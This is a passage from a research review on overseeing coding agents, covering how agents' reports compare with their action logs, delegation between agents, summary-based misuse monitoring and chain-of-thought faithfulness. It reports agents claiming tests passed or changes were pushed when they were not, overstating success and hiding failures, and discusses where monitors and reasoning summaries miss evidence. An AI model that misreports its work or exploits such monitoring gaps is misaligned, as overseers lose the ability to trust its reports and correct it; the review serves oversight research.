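The agent then reports, "All tests pass." To link this outcome claim, the software has to work out what kind of action could establish it, in this case a test run. It finds the latest test run, action 63, and checks that it covered all the tests and reported no failures, and that nothing the tests depend on changed afterwards. Action 64 changed only the release notes, so the claim holds and the software links it to action 63. If action 64 had changed the payment code, action 63 would show only that an earlier version had passed.

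In the original run, the correct result is a warning that no test run exists. Software that looked for any action involving tests would instead link the claim to a text search in the test files, giving a false statement a source. An agent that picks its own evidence could make the same mistake. Links also can't show what a report omits, and reports omit most actions. If the agent never mentions the configuration file, the report has no sentence that could link to it.

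Aporia makes the connection earlier, by generating tests for each decision before the agent writes the program. If the programmer decides who may open a paper, one test might log in as a reviewer and try to open it. A plain-language note describes each test, so the programmer can check it without reading the code. This check matters because the AI writes both the tests and the program, and the same misunderstanding could affect both.

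The user studies don't show how much links help on their own. Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia as a whole, and Pu and colleagues did the same with Sidecar, whose cards include supporting snippets. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a linked checklist that hardly improved accuracy, but it also differed from the ordinary trace in more than its links. To measure the effect of links, an experiment would have to compare the same display with and without them. Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct link if they expect too much of the evidence. The silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment, for example, had all passed the automatic checks.

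### Whether the extra effort is worthwhile

One objection to these views is that they bring back the work a summary was supposed to save. Median mental demand doubled with Sidecar. One participant felt caught in a loop because each new suggestion arrived before they had finished thinking about the last one. Another disliked having to make small decisions at the same time as big ones. If several agents were running at once, as four of the participants sometimes had, the cards would also compete with each other for attention.

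But reviewers may need to put in some effort to remain able to judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight tools should support critical judgment so that users keep their expertise. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot whose users wrote the code themselves. People with the agent did better on the first task but understood their code less well, and they did no better when they had to extend it without help. They still preferred the agent, so users' preferences are a poor guide to how much effort a tool should require. However, writing code takes far more work than reading a card, and the study doesn't show that reading a few cards would preserve the same understanding.

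The reply also depends on the kind of effort involved. Sidecar's users welcomed having to think about the problem, but they also spent effort interpreting the suggestions and relating them to the main conversation. Relating them is the same mental integration that made folded diagrams harder to use, and it teaches a reviewer little. VibeTrace's faster answers show that a view can restore detail without slowing every answer.

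Designers can reduce the waste. Sidecar's users coped best with suggestions about the agent's current step or the next one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. In the library upgrade, this could put the new setting next to the code that depended on the old one, if the unit included both stages.

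The added demand may also be less of a problem than the comparison in the Sidecar study suggests. Without the panel, participants spent part of their waits texting, shopping or reading lunch menus, which took little effort but didn't involve reviewing the agent's work. Someone who would otherwise have sat idle gives up little by spending a minute on a decision card, and may prevent a wasted run. It is less certain that people would keep reading the cards, since five of the 16 participants said that novelty had contributed to their engagement, and the cards are deliberately easy to ignore.

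## Comparisons of agents' reports with their action logs

Sidecar and VibeTrace are research prototypes. A developer using an ordinary coding agent often reads little more than the agent's own report, so it matters how much of the work the report covers and whether its claims are true. Researchers can check both against the action log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's plan, log and self-report for each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code. Because prose can't be compared directly with a list of commands, they turned all three records into sequences of six types of action: reading or searching, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing task lists or sub-agents, and everything else.

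A language model picked out the planned steps and the claims in the report. Fixed rules then checked just under half of the claims against the log, mostly by looking for the file or command named in the claim. A model judged nearly all the rest.

### Four measures and an invented session

P is the plan, L is the log, R is the report and |X| is the number of items in X. LCS(X, Y) is the length of the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of action types that appears in both X and Y in the same order, with gaps allowed.

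- **Omission** is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to: 1 − (actions referred to) / |L|.
- **Recoverability** is how well a model that sees only the report can list the types of action in the log. The score, called F1, is 2 × (correct items) / (items listed + |L|), so it falls if the list contains wrong items or misses actions.
- **Divergence** is how far the agent departed from its plan: 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.
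- **The repair index** is LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|. It is positive when the report fits the plan better than the log.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the date format on invoices, and the session leaves these records:

| Record | Contents | Types of action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the date code, correct it, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Log | Opened the date code and a test file, edited the date code, searched for the old format, edited the invoice template and a settings file, reopened the settings file and the date code | read, read, write, read, write, write, read, read |
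| Report | "I corrected the date code and ran the tests." | write, execute |

The report refers to one of the eight logged actions, so omission is 7/8, or 0.875. A model that reads the report lists one write and one execute. Only the write is correct, so recoverability is 2 × 1 / (2 + 8), or 0.20. The log contains the first two planned steps in order but not the third, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The agent reported the plan as if it had carried it out. Both of the report's claims fit the plan but only one fits the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

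The measures depend on how the agent carries out a step. If it had searched for the old format by running a command, the search would count as "execute", and divergence and the repair index would both fall to 0 even though the tests never ran.

### What high omission means

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session, and the model given only the report rebuilt the log with an F1 of 0.20. Both figures are low largely because the reports are shorter than the logs.

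The method matches each claim to at most one action, so the median report's four claims can cover at most four of the median session's 59 actions. That puts omission at 0.93 or higher, and the study's median was 0.95. Similarly, a model that lists four actions and gets them all right scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, and the median was 0.14. The researchers also told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, so a developer who knows how agents work could fill in more actions than the model did.

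A sentence such as "I updated every call to the old function" counts as a reference to one action even if the agent edited thirty files. Most readers would say it covers all thirty.

Which actions a report omits matters more than how many. In the library upgrade, a report with four claims would have an omission of at least 0.93 whether or not one of them mentioned the changed setting. The developer needs to know about the setting but doesn't need a list of the files the agent opened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich flagged 1,148 actions in the logs as hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders, but didn't publish how often the reports mentioned them, which would be more useful to a reviewer than the 9.4% figure.

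The amount a report omits is also a poor warning sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened, after adjusting for the length of the session and the report.

### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents left an average of 28% of the planned steps undone. Developers were no more likely to correct the code when the agent had departed further from its plan, so these omissions weren't a sign of bad work.

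When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to match the log better than they matched the plan. As execution departed from the plan, the reports moved closer to the plan, with a correlation of 0.55 between divergence and the repair index. This correlation held after the researchers controlled for the lengths of all three records. But the median repair index across all sessions was zero, so reports don't generally favour the plan.

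If the result is right, a report is least reliable about the course of the work when something unexpected happened, which is also when a reviewer most needs it. But part of the correlation may come from the method, which assigns types from word cues in the plan and the report, but from the tool and the command in the log. If the cues misclassify a phrase that appears in both the plan and the report, divergence and the repair index rise together, even if the report is accurate. The researchers hand-checked the model's extraction of planned steps, with good results (an F1 of 0.81), but this doesn't test the word cues.

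### Claims without an action behind them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared 99 claims with the logs by hand. These are five of them, starting with the "All tests pass" case mentioned earlier:

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | File reads and text searches in test files, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Three edits and a status check, but no push | No |
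| "Created PR #117." | Checks on an automated build and file reads, but no command to create a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, edits, a commit and a push | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a comment | Yes |

An unsupported claim can still be true. Pull request 117 (a proposal to merge changes into the project) may exist because the developer created it, and the tests might pass if somebody ran them. The log shows only that the agent had not done what it reported, or had not obtained the evidence for it.

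In the first case, the text searches were typed commands, which count as "execute". Comparing action types would therefore miss one of the clearest unsupported claims in the study, which a person found only by reading the commands.

The model that judged claims was a poor substitute for the person who coded them by hand. The model found support for 66 of the 99 claims, while the person found support for 36. Their agreement, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, was 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion about the rate of false claims. The omission result is safer, because a lenient judge counts too many actions as reported and so underestimates omissions.

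In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used human annotation to check 435 reports from SWE-chat against the conversation and tool records that preceded each one. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The researchers describe this as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing, so the true share in the sample could be higher.

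They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work:

- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the main project, while the pull request was tracking a contributor's separate copy.
- An agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine but concerned the previous version.
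- A plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user it should start normally, and it hung on the next attempt.

These are harder to catch than a missing test run, because the log contains an action that seems to support the claim. Software that linked the word "pushed" to a push command would find one in the first case, but the reviewer would still have to check where the push went.

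Missing and outdated evidence also appears in controlled tests. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, found six unsupported completion reports in one part of the study. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The same problem occurs in the earlier example, where an agent edits the payment code after its last successful test.

Some settings produce few false reports. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents on tasks that asked for new tests. The two agents with readable logs ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. The study confirmed only 13 overclaims in an experiment with more than 500 steps, but it counted only work that failed most or all of its hidden tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures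 in some customer-service tasks, but in only 3% in a telecom setting where the user could also act on the system. The 37% figure is therefore specific to the kind of work studied and the annotators' standard of evidence.

### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, of which 22.6% involved inaccurate self-reporting, typically a premature claim that something worked or was finished. In a hand-checked sample of 200 episodes, 93% were genuine.

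The 22.6% is a share of complaints, not of reports, and it could rise just because agents got better at other things. The study also misses false reports that developers believed, since they had no reason to complain about them. These are the errors that a summarised view would hide.

The share of inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. When the researchers analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise wasn't statistically significant in either group. Command-line sessions had a higher share of inaccurate reports and became more common later in the period, so the changing mix may explain some of the rise.

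Most episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did not damage the system. Where the conversation showed that a problem had been fixed, 91% of the fixes followed a developer's objection. Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out each of the admitted false reports that Yang, He and colleagues traced.

### Reports passed between agents

A coordinating agent that relies on its sub-agents' reports has the same problem as a human reviewer who relies on such reports. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by giving four models questions about books, economic growth, Nobel laureates and products. A single agent either searched the web itself or acted as a coordinator that sent questions to sub-agents and received only their answers.

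Delegation made the most difference when something went wrong. When a website refused access during the search for an item, single agents answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 52% to 54% for the delegated systems. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, but a coordinator learns of it only if the sub-agent mentions it. The lost information may not explain the whole gap, because the single agents and the delegated systems may have met refusals on different questions.

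Telling sub-agents to list in their reports the pages they couldn't open helped only one of the two models the researchers tried it on. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures rose from 43% to 51% in one delegated system and from 35% to 44% in another, while a single GPT-5 agent scored 89%. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model, by 8 or 9 points. All four models are at least a year old, and newer ones may delegate better.

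Information also gets lost when a coordinator delegates to a sub-agent. A GPT-5 coordinator was asked when the novel *The Night We Met* came out, but told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015, but the novel is from 2026. A reviewer who opened the sub-agent's log would see a sensible search and a correct answer, and would find the error only by comparing the sub-agent's instructions with the original request. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counts at least 29 of 292 software builds in which the coordinator had a necessary detail but never passed it on.

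Agents often pass on false claims from their sub-agents. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had 14 models summarise documents with the help of a sub-agent, and replaced one main claim in each of the sub-agent's summaries with a false one. The main agents repeated the false claim 40% of the time on average. In a second test, with questions about long documents, the figure was 95%, and 92% for questions that the models could answer correctly without the sub-agent. Agents sometimes questioned a false result in their reasoning and then passed it on without a warning, so a person who read only the final answer wouldn't learn of the doubt.

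How much a chain of agents loses in total is less clear. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models the number of findings that reach the top as:

findings kept = Cᵏ × N^(1 − δ)

Here N is the number of findings, k is the number of levels at which an agent summarises, C is the chance that a single finding survives one summary, and δ reflects how a finding becomes easier to lose among many others. With the paper's estimate of 0.57 for C, two levels keep 57% of the findings that one level would, and three keep about 33%. But the estimate comes from how often an agent mentioned a lone search result in its next message, not from sub-agents' reports, so it counts a useless result that the agent ignored as a lost finding.

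*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested actual chains under easier conditions and found much smaller losses. It passed messages containing twelve facts through six agents in a row, each told to pass on the complete message. At least 97% of the facts survived with a strong model, and 61% to 82% survived with a very small one, depending on the format. Passing a message along therefore doesn't have to lose much information, but sub-agents usually condense their work instead of copying it, which means choosing what to leave out.

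Zeng also planted a wrong name halfway along the small model's chains. The error reached the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message could have revealed the right name, so the later agents needed access to the source to correct it, however carefully they relayed the message.

Some systems therefore pass evidence along with the conclusions. *SearchSwarm* (2026) requires sub-agents to cite a web address for every important conclusion, and the main agent includes citations in its final answer for the user to follow. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) removed the state of the work, the request for a change and the supporting evidence from sub-agents' messages, one at a time. Removing the evidence reduced success the most. These experiments measured the agents' performance, not what a person could learn from the final report, so they give only indirect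 evidence about human review.

### Omission, honest error and deception

If a sub-agent had changed the setting in the library upgrade and not mentioned it, the main agent could have written an incomplete report without hiding anything it knew. The developer would see the same report if the main agent had known about the change and concealed it. Three kinds of failure can lie behind a misleading report:

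- **Omission:** the report leaves out something that happened.
- **Honest error:** the report contains a false claim because the agent lacked the right information or misread it.
- **Deception:** the agent has the right information, has recognised it as such, and reports something else.

With a complete log, a reviewer can tell whether a report omits an action and often whether a claim is false. However, Yang, He and colleagues had to set aside 56 of 395 admitted problem claims because the records didn't establish the state of the work. It is much harder to use logs to tell error from deception. When Tang and colleagues labelled the causes of each episode, nearly half of the labels for inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine".

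A log can show at most what information had reached the agent. In a simulated market described in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents made 137 false claims about payments. In 73% of these cases, the agent had successfully read the payment ledger within the previous simulated day. These claims look like lies, but the log doesn't show whether the model used the ledger when it wrote them. Agents also made 70 false claims about product transfers, which are easier to explain as guesses because the agents had no tool that could check them.

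The agent's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence of deception. In one *DecepEval* (2026) case, an agent that had to revoke a login credential noted that it couldn't reach the system and didn't know whether the credential was still valid, then reported the job as completed. A log of actions alone would show only the failed attempts. *DecepEval* also ran its tasks with and without incentives to misreport, and agents deceived more often when the incentives were present. Misreading alone would not obviously produce that difference, so such comparisons can provide evidence about motive that a single log can't. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that all 11 agents it tested sometimes hid failures or claimed work they hadn't done when something blocked the task.

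A developer deciding whether to merge a change often doesn't need to know whether a false "all tests pass" was an honest error, because it is a reason to reject the work whatever caused it. She needs the test output, which is sometimes already in the log. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), at least 43 of 300 failed coding attempts had produced output naming a test that also failed in the final grading. Safety staff do need to know the cause, since better checks may prevent an honest error but won't necessarily stop an agent that misreports what the checks found.

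## Summaries written by a separate model, and models as reviewers

If an agent can't be relied on to describe its own work, a second model could read the log and write the summary instead. The second model didn't do the work, so it has no failures of its own to leave out and no abandoned plan to report in place of what was actually done.

How much a second model helps depends on what it reads and what it is told to report. In the library upgrade, a summariser that received only the agent's closing message would rephrase "all tests pass". One that received the full log and was told to list every test command and its result could report that there were none. If it were told instead to describe the main actions, it might still write that the agent had tested the upgrade, because nothing in the log flags the missing test run. Connecting the changed setting with the rewritten code would be as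 hard for the summariser as it is for the developer.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic built one of the best-documented systems of this kind to find people who misuse its models. In October 2024 it released computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer. Its existing safeguards relied on classifiers, programs that judge one exchange at a time. These can miss a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks, because each request to click a button could come from someone testing a website. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the addition, which works in three steps:

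1. A model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) of text and images to a few hundred tokens on the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It lists the types of use, analyses possible harms, assigns a harm level and cites representative interactions.
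3. The harm level determines which reports go to a person. If the reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of others. Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

The random sample is valuable because the summariser selects which evidence to cite, and a reviewer who read only that evidence couldn't tell whether it was typical.

The second step reveals click farms, since their pattern appears only across many interactions. The instructions also tell the model to flag harms that aren't on its list, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour the team found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

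Anthropic's staff compared the interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. The summariser was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now two years old. Sumers and colleagues don't say how many summaries the staff checked, and they call the user-level reports "highly reliable" without a figure.

A 4% error rate matters more for harms that occur in a single interaction than for those spread across many. If that rate held across a report on 300 interactions, about 12 of the summaries would have serious inaccuracies. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 288, but reviewers might miss a single attempt to buy explosives if its summary was one of the 12.

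Checking the reports was also better at finding false alarms than misses. Reviewers opened the original prompts only after a report had raised suspicion, so both the system and the reviewers would have missed a harmful user whose report looked harmless. Sumers and colleagues describe the work as early research and acknowledge that the quality of these reports is hard to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. They keep the summariser's exact instructions secret to make it harder for users to phrase harmful requests in ways that produce an innocent summary. Misleading text from a website in an agent's log could distort a summary in the same way.

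The team planned to extend the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a later report on misuse cases, Anthropic says that the method, classifiers and a related tool called Clio helped it find accounts that it then banned. One belonged to a business that ran political-style influence networks for several clients. Anthropic doesn't say in the report how much each tool contributed.

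A report on hundreds of runs would be more useful to safety staff looking for an agent's recurring faults than to a developer who has to accept or reject one run.

### The reasoning that users see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and between actions. This text, called the *chain of thought*, can contain doubts that the final report leaves out, as in the *DecepEval* case of the login credential.

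Ordinary customers of Anthropic and OpenAI don't see the models' original reasoning text. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Thinking*, a different model summarises Claude's reasoning, and no setting returns the original. The newest models return no reasoning text by default, so developers have to request the summary. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, according to an earlier Anthropic guide, *Extended thinking*. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request.

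Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between actions for the person watching. Users see summaries of these updates too, usually a sentence or two long. Anthropic warns that the models write fewer updates at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, which are often the hardest runs for a person to follow.

One reason for the summaries is that competitors could use the full text to train their own models. A blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (rud.is, 2026) describes a related defence for the Claude Fable 5 model, in which a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrites passages of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls as shorter paraphrases. Another reason is that raw reasoning can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Both reasons are understandable, but they mean that the summaries have to withhold detail that a reviewer may need.

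A summary can also be mistaken for the model's original reasoning. In OpenAI's sample, a user asks for the capital of France, and the summariser writes in the first person, "I'm looking at a straightforward question". It adds that it might be nice to include a hint of the city's charm. The actual answer is one plain sentence. Nothing in the style of the summary shows that it is a summary.

A model may have reasoned even when its summary is empty. Anthropic's software returns empty reasoning blocks by design when a developer hasn't asked for the text. The OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* describes a fault in which one summary setting returned nothing on several models while the other settings still worked.

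### From the model's process to its stated reasoning

A reasoning summary may omit what drove a model's decision, either because the model didn't write it down or because the summariser didn't keep it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the internal computation, the raw reasoning, the processed reasoning and the explanation in the interface. Information can be lost or distorted at each step.

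Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can fail to be, each of which needs its own test:

| Failure | What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation after the fact | The model has already settled on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
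| Scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter the reasoning, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| Hidden encoding | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether performance falls |

Many reasoning steps seem to come after the model has made its decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares stopping a model's reasoning at a step classified as confabulated with stopping it at a matched ordinary step. Stopping at the confabulated step more often left the final answer still correct or improved it, which suggests that the model didn't need the remaining steps.

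*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, even when the models couldn't reach the answer without written reasoning. A model may need to write out a calculation and still leave out why it favoured a particular result.

Li and colleagues looked for a link between a model's stated reasoning and its internal computation as it searched code for security flaws. They found a pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that was associated with statements identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This suggests that the internal state behind that step of the reasoning had some influence on the answer, but the difference is modest (p = 0.051) and doesn't show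 that the whole explanation was faithful.

Raw reasoning is still useful evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that when models exploit a flaw in their training or manipulate data, they often write this explicitly in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, although it used only one type of hint.

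Results for the latest models are mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, as Davies and Bearman describe. The model could do many more tasks without written reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. Google found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning was still readable. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. The three companies use different tests, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of how much is lost in this first gap.

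### From the stated reasoning to the summary

There is less research on the second gap, because outsiders rarely have both the full reasoning and its summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's displayed summaries were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning and that some turned a tentative statement into a definite one. The researchers searched for such distortions, so their examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

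When a summary leaves out a hedge, it can matter more than leaving out a paragraph. Suppose the agent in the library upgrade reasons, "The existing tests probably cover this function, but I haven't run them." A summary that reads "The existing tests cover this function" omits that the agent was unsure and hadn't run the tests. Li and colleagues expect summaries to remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and to make reasoning look more coherent than it was, but they didn't test this.

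Researchers could measure the loss more systematically. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) studies summaries that a model uses to continue its own work. It extracts items such as numbers, coordinates and moves from both texts, and calculates:

recall = items in both the reasoning and the summary / items in the reasoning

bad-item rate = summary items that are absent from the reasoning or conflict with it / items in the summary

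If the reasoning contains 20 items, and a summary contains six of them plus two wrong ones, recall is 6/20, or 0.30, and the bad-item rate is 2/8, or 0.25. Low recall is unavoidable in a short summary. The bad-item rate is more useful to a reviewer because it counts items that the model never wrote. However, rules that extract numbers and moves would not detect that a summary had dropped the word "probably". Anthropic says in its documentation that summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking, but it gives neither rate.

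Tests on ordinary documents suggest that models can still improve as summarisers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries beat those of five models on faithfulness in 68% of comparisons on average, where 50% would mean equal quality. Telling the models to list the main claims and their evidence first reduced this only to 65%. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies summaries that depart from a claim in the document without saying so. Its classification includes cases in which the summariser's reasoning supports reporting the claim faithfully but the summary still departs from it.

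Omissions by the model and by the summariser compound. Suppose a hint influences a model's answer in 100 runs, the stated reasoning mentions it in 50, and the summaries keep 60% of those mentions. The reader learns of the hint in 30 runs. A perfect summariser would raise this only to 50, because it can't restore what the model left out.

Raw reasoning isn't always better for a human reader, though. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report that printed "plain-language interpretations" of sub-agents' reasoning beside the original text, presumably because the original was hard to follow. Anyone who doubts an interpretation can check it against the original. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators, access to unsummarised reasoning. Companies have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator,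 in a pilot assessment. Such access would help safety reviewers, but not an ordinary developer who has to approve a run.

### When the reviewer is a model

Companies also use models to review other models' work, because people can't keep up with the volume. A model doesn't get bored reading hundreds of steps, so the reasons for giving it a summary are different from those for a person. But how the work is presented can still affect the model's judgement.

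In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues tested this with 19 restaurant recommendations. Each task set several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and supplied excerpts from customer reviews. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or violated exactly one, and the excerpts always included the review that exposed the violation. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the *procedural trace*, an account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work. There were four versions:

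- no trace
- a concise trace with four steps
- a detailed trace that went through each requirement
- a detailed trace with an added claim to have re-examined one requirement, which was false when the recommendation was wrong

They also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, for 4,560 judgements, of which 4,551 were usable. These are the pooled results without restaurant names:

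| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with added claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell good work from bad, didn't fall as the trace grew, even when the trace included a false claim to have checked the violated requirement. The models identified the right requirement for 98% of the errors they caught. But they caught almost every error even without a trace, so the experiment can't show whether an elaborate trace would hide an error that was harder to find.

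The criterion, or readiness to reject, did change. The models rejected more work as the trace became more elaborate, and nearly all the extra rejections were of correct work, so accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%. In 1,000 reviews split evenly between correct and flawed work, a detailed trace would prevent about 7 missed errors and cause about 105 more false alarms. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

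This is the opposite of what happened with people who accepted an agent's wrong answers because its process seemed reasonable, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison, and no people judged the restaurant recommendations. With the most elaborate trace, Qwen's model wrongly rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58% with no trace. The rates for two versions of Claude Opus rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

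Adding restaurant names to the excerpts helped all five models. Without the names, the stated reason for about 60% of false alarms was that a review couldn't be matched to a restaurant. That reason disappeared once the names were included, and Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate trace fell from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, three of the five models rejected more correct work as the trace grew. A dashboard that groups all complaints about price but drops the names would create the same difficulty, as would a summary of an agent's run that listed three failed checks without naming the files.

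Qwen's confidence scores did not help identify its mistakes. They averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Chen and colleagues also report confidence for other models, and it was 7 to 16 points lower when those models were wrong.

Errors that require expert judgement are a much harder test. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's reasoning about the code's security, that model's answer and the correct answer. The jury had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the three models under review, the jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across all three models under review, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

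In one case, a model argued that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The jury accepted this unanimously. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the copy would fit. The jury already had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, so a fuller record wouldn't have helped.

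When the researchers told the jury to quote code in support of each condition, it went to the other extreme and labelled almost nothing correct. Instructions can therefore greatly change how strictly a model judges without making it a good judge. Two people with the same information agreed moderately with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56), while the jury's kappa with either person was only about 0.15.

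*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) required model reviewers to support each finding with exact quotations or step numbers, and kept only reports whose quotations matched the source. Software can easily do this check, which rules out invented evidence, but a genuine quotation may still not support the finding.

### A shorter record with the original step numbers

In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) wanted a model to find the earliest mistake that played a decisive part in the failure of a run by several agents. They shortened the record with fixed rules instead of having a model rewrite it, so most of the text comes straight from the log. They also used step numbers in the record itself.

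The software starts from the final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and numbers, identifiers and quoted text that recur in different steps. It then presents the selected steps in detail, each with its original step number and the name of the agent responsible. It replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier occurrence, and adds references to related steps by other agents. It cuts very long passages and marks the cuts. A brief overview covers the whole run, including the steps the software didn't select, with the original step numbers.

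Luo and colleagues tested the method on 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. They also removed its two main parts, first separately and then together:

| What the model received | Exact step found, DeepSeek | Exact step found, GLM | Tokens used, relative to CoLFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLFA's record | 21.8% | 23.6% | 1 |
| The selected steps in full, without references or overview | 19.3% | 20.4% | about 1.4 |
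| All steps, condensed | 19.7% | 20.7% | about 1.5 |
| The complete original record | 17.9% | 19.3% | 2.3 |

Shortening the record therefore reduced token use and slightly improved the results. CoLFA beat the most accurate competing method by about 3 percentage points with DeepSeek and 2 with GLM, and used 80% to 90% fewer tokens. On a second set of 184 mostly shorter runs, it found the exact step in 45% to 47% of cases with three models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5.

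This is the clearest evidence that condensing a record can help a reviewer find errors, although the reviewer is a model. The advantage probably comes from how the rules select and connect the steps. Suppose one agent in the library upgrade had installed the new version and another had rewritten the code. If the name of the changed setting appeared in both agents' steps, the software could link those steps across the stages, which a list of stages doesn't do. If the new code relied on the setting without naming it, the software might not link them.

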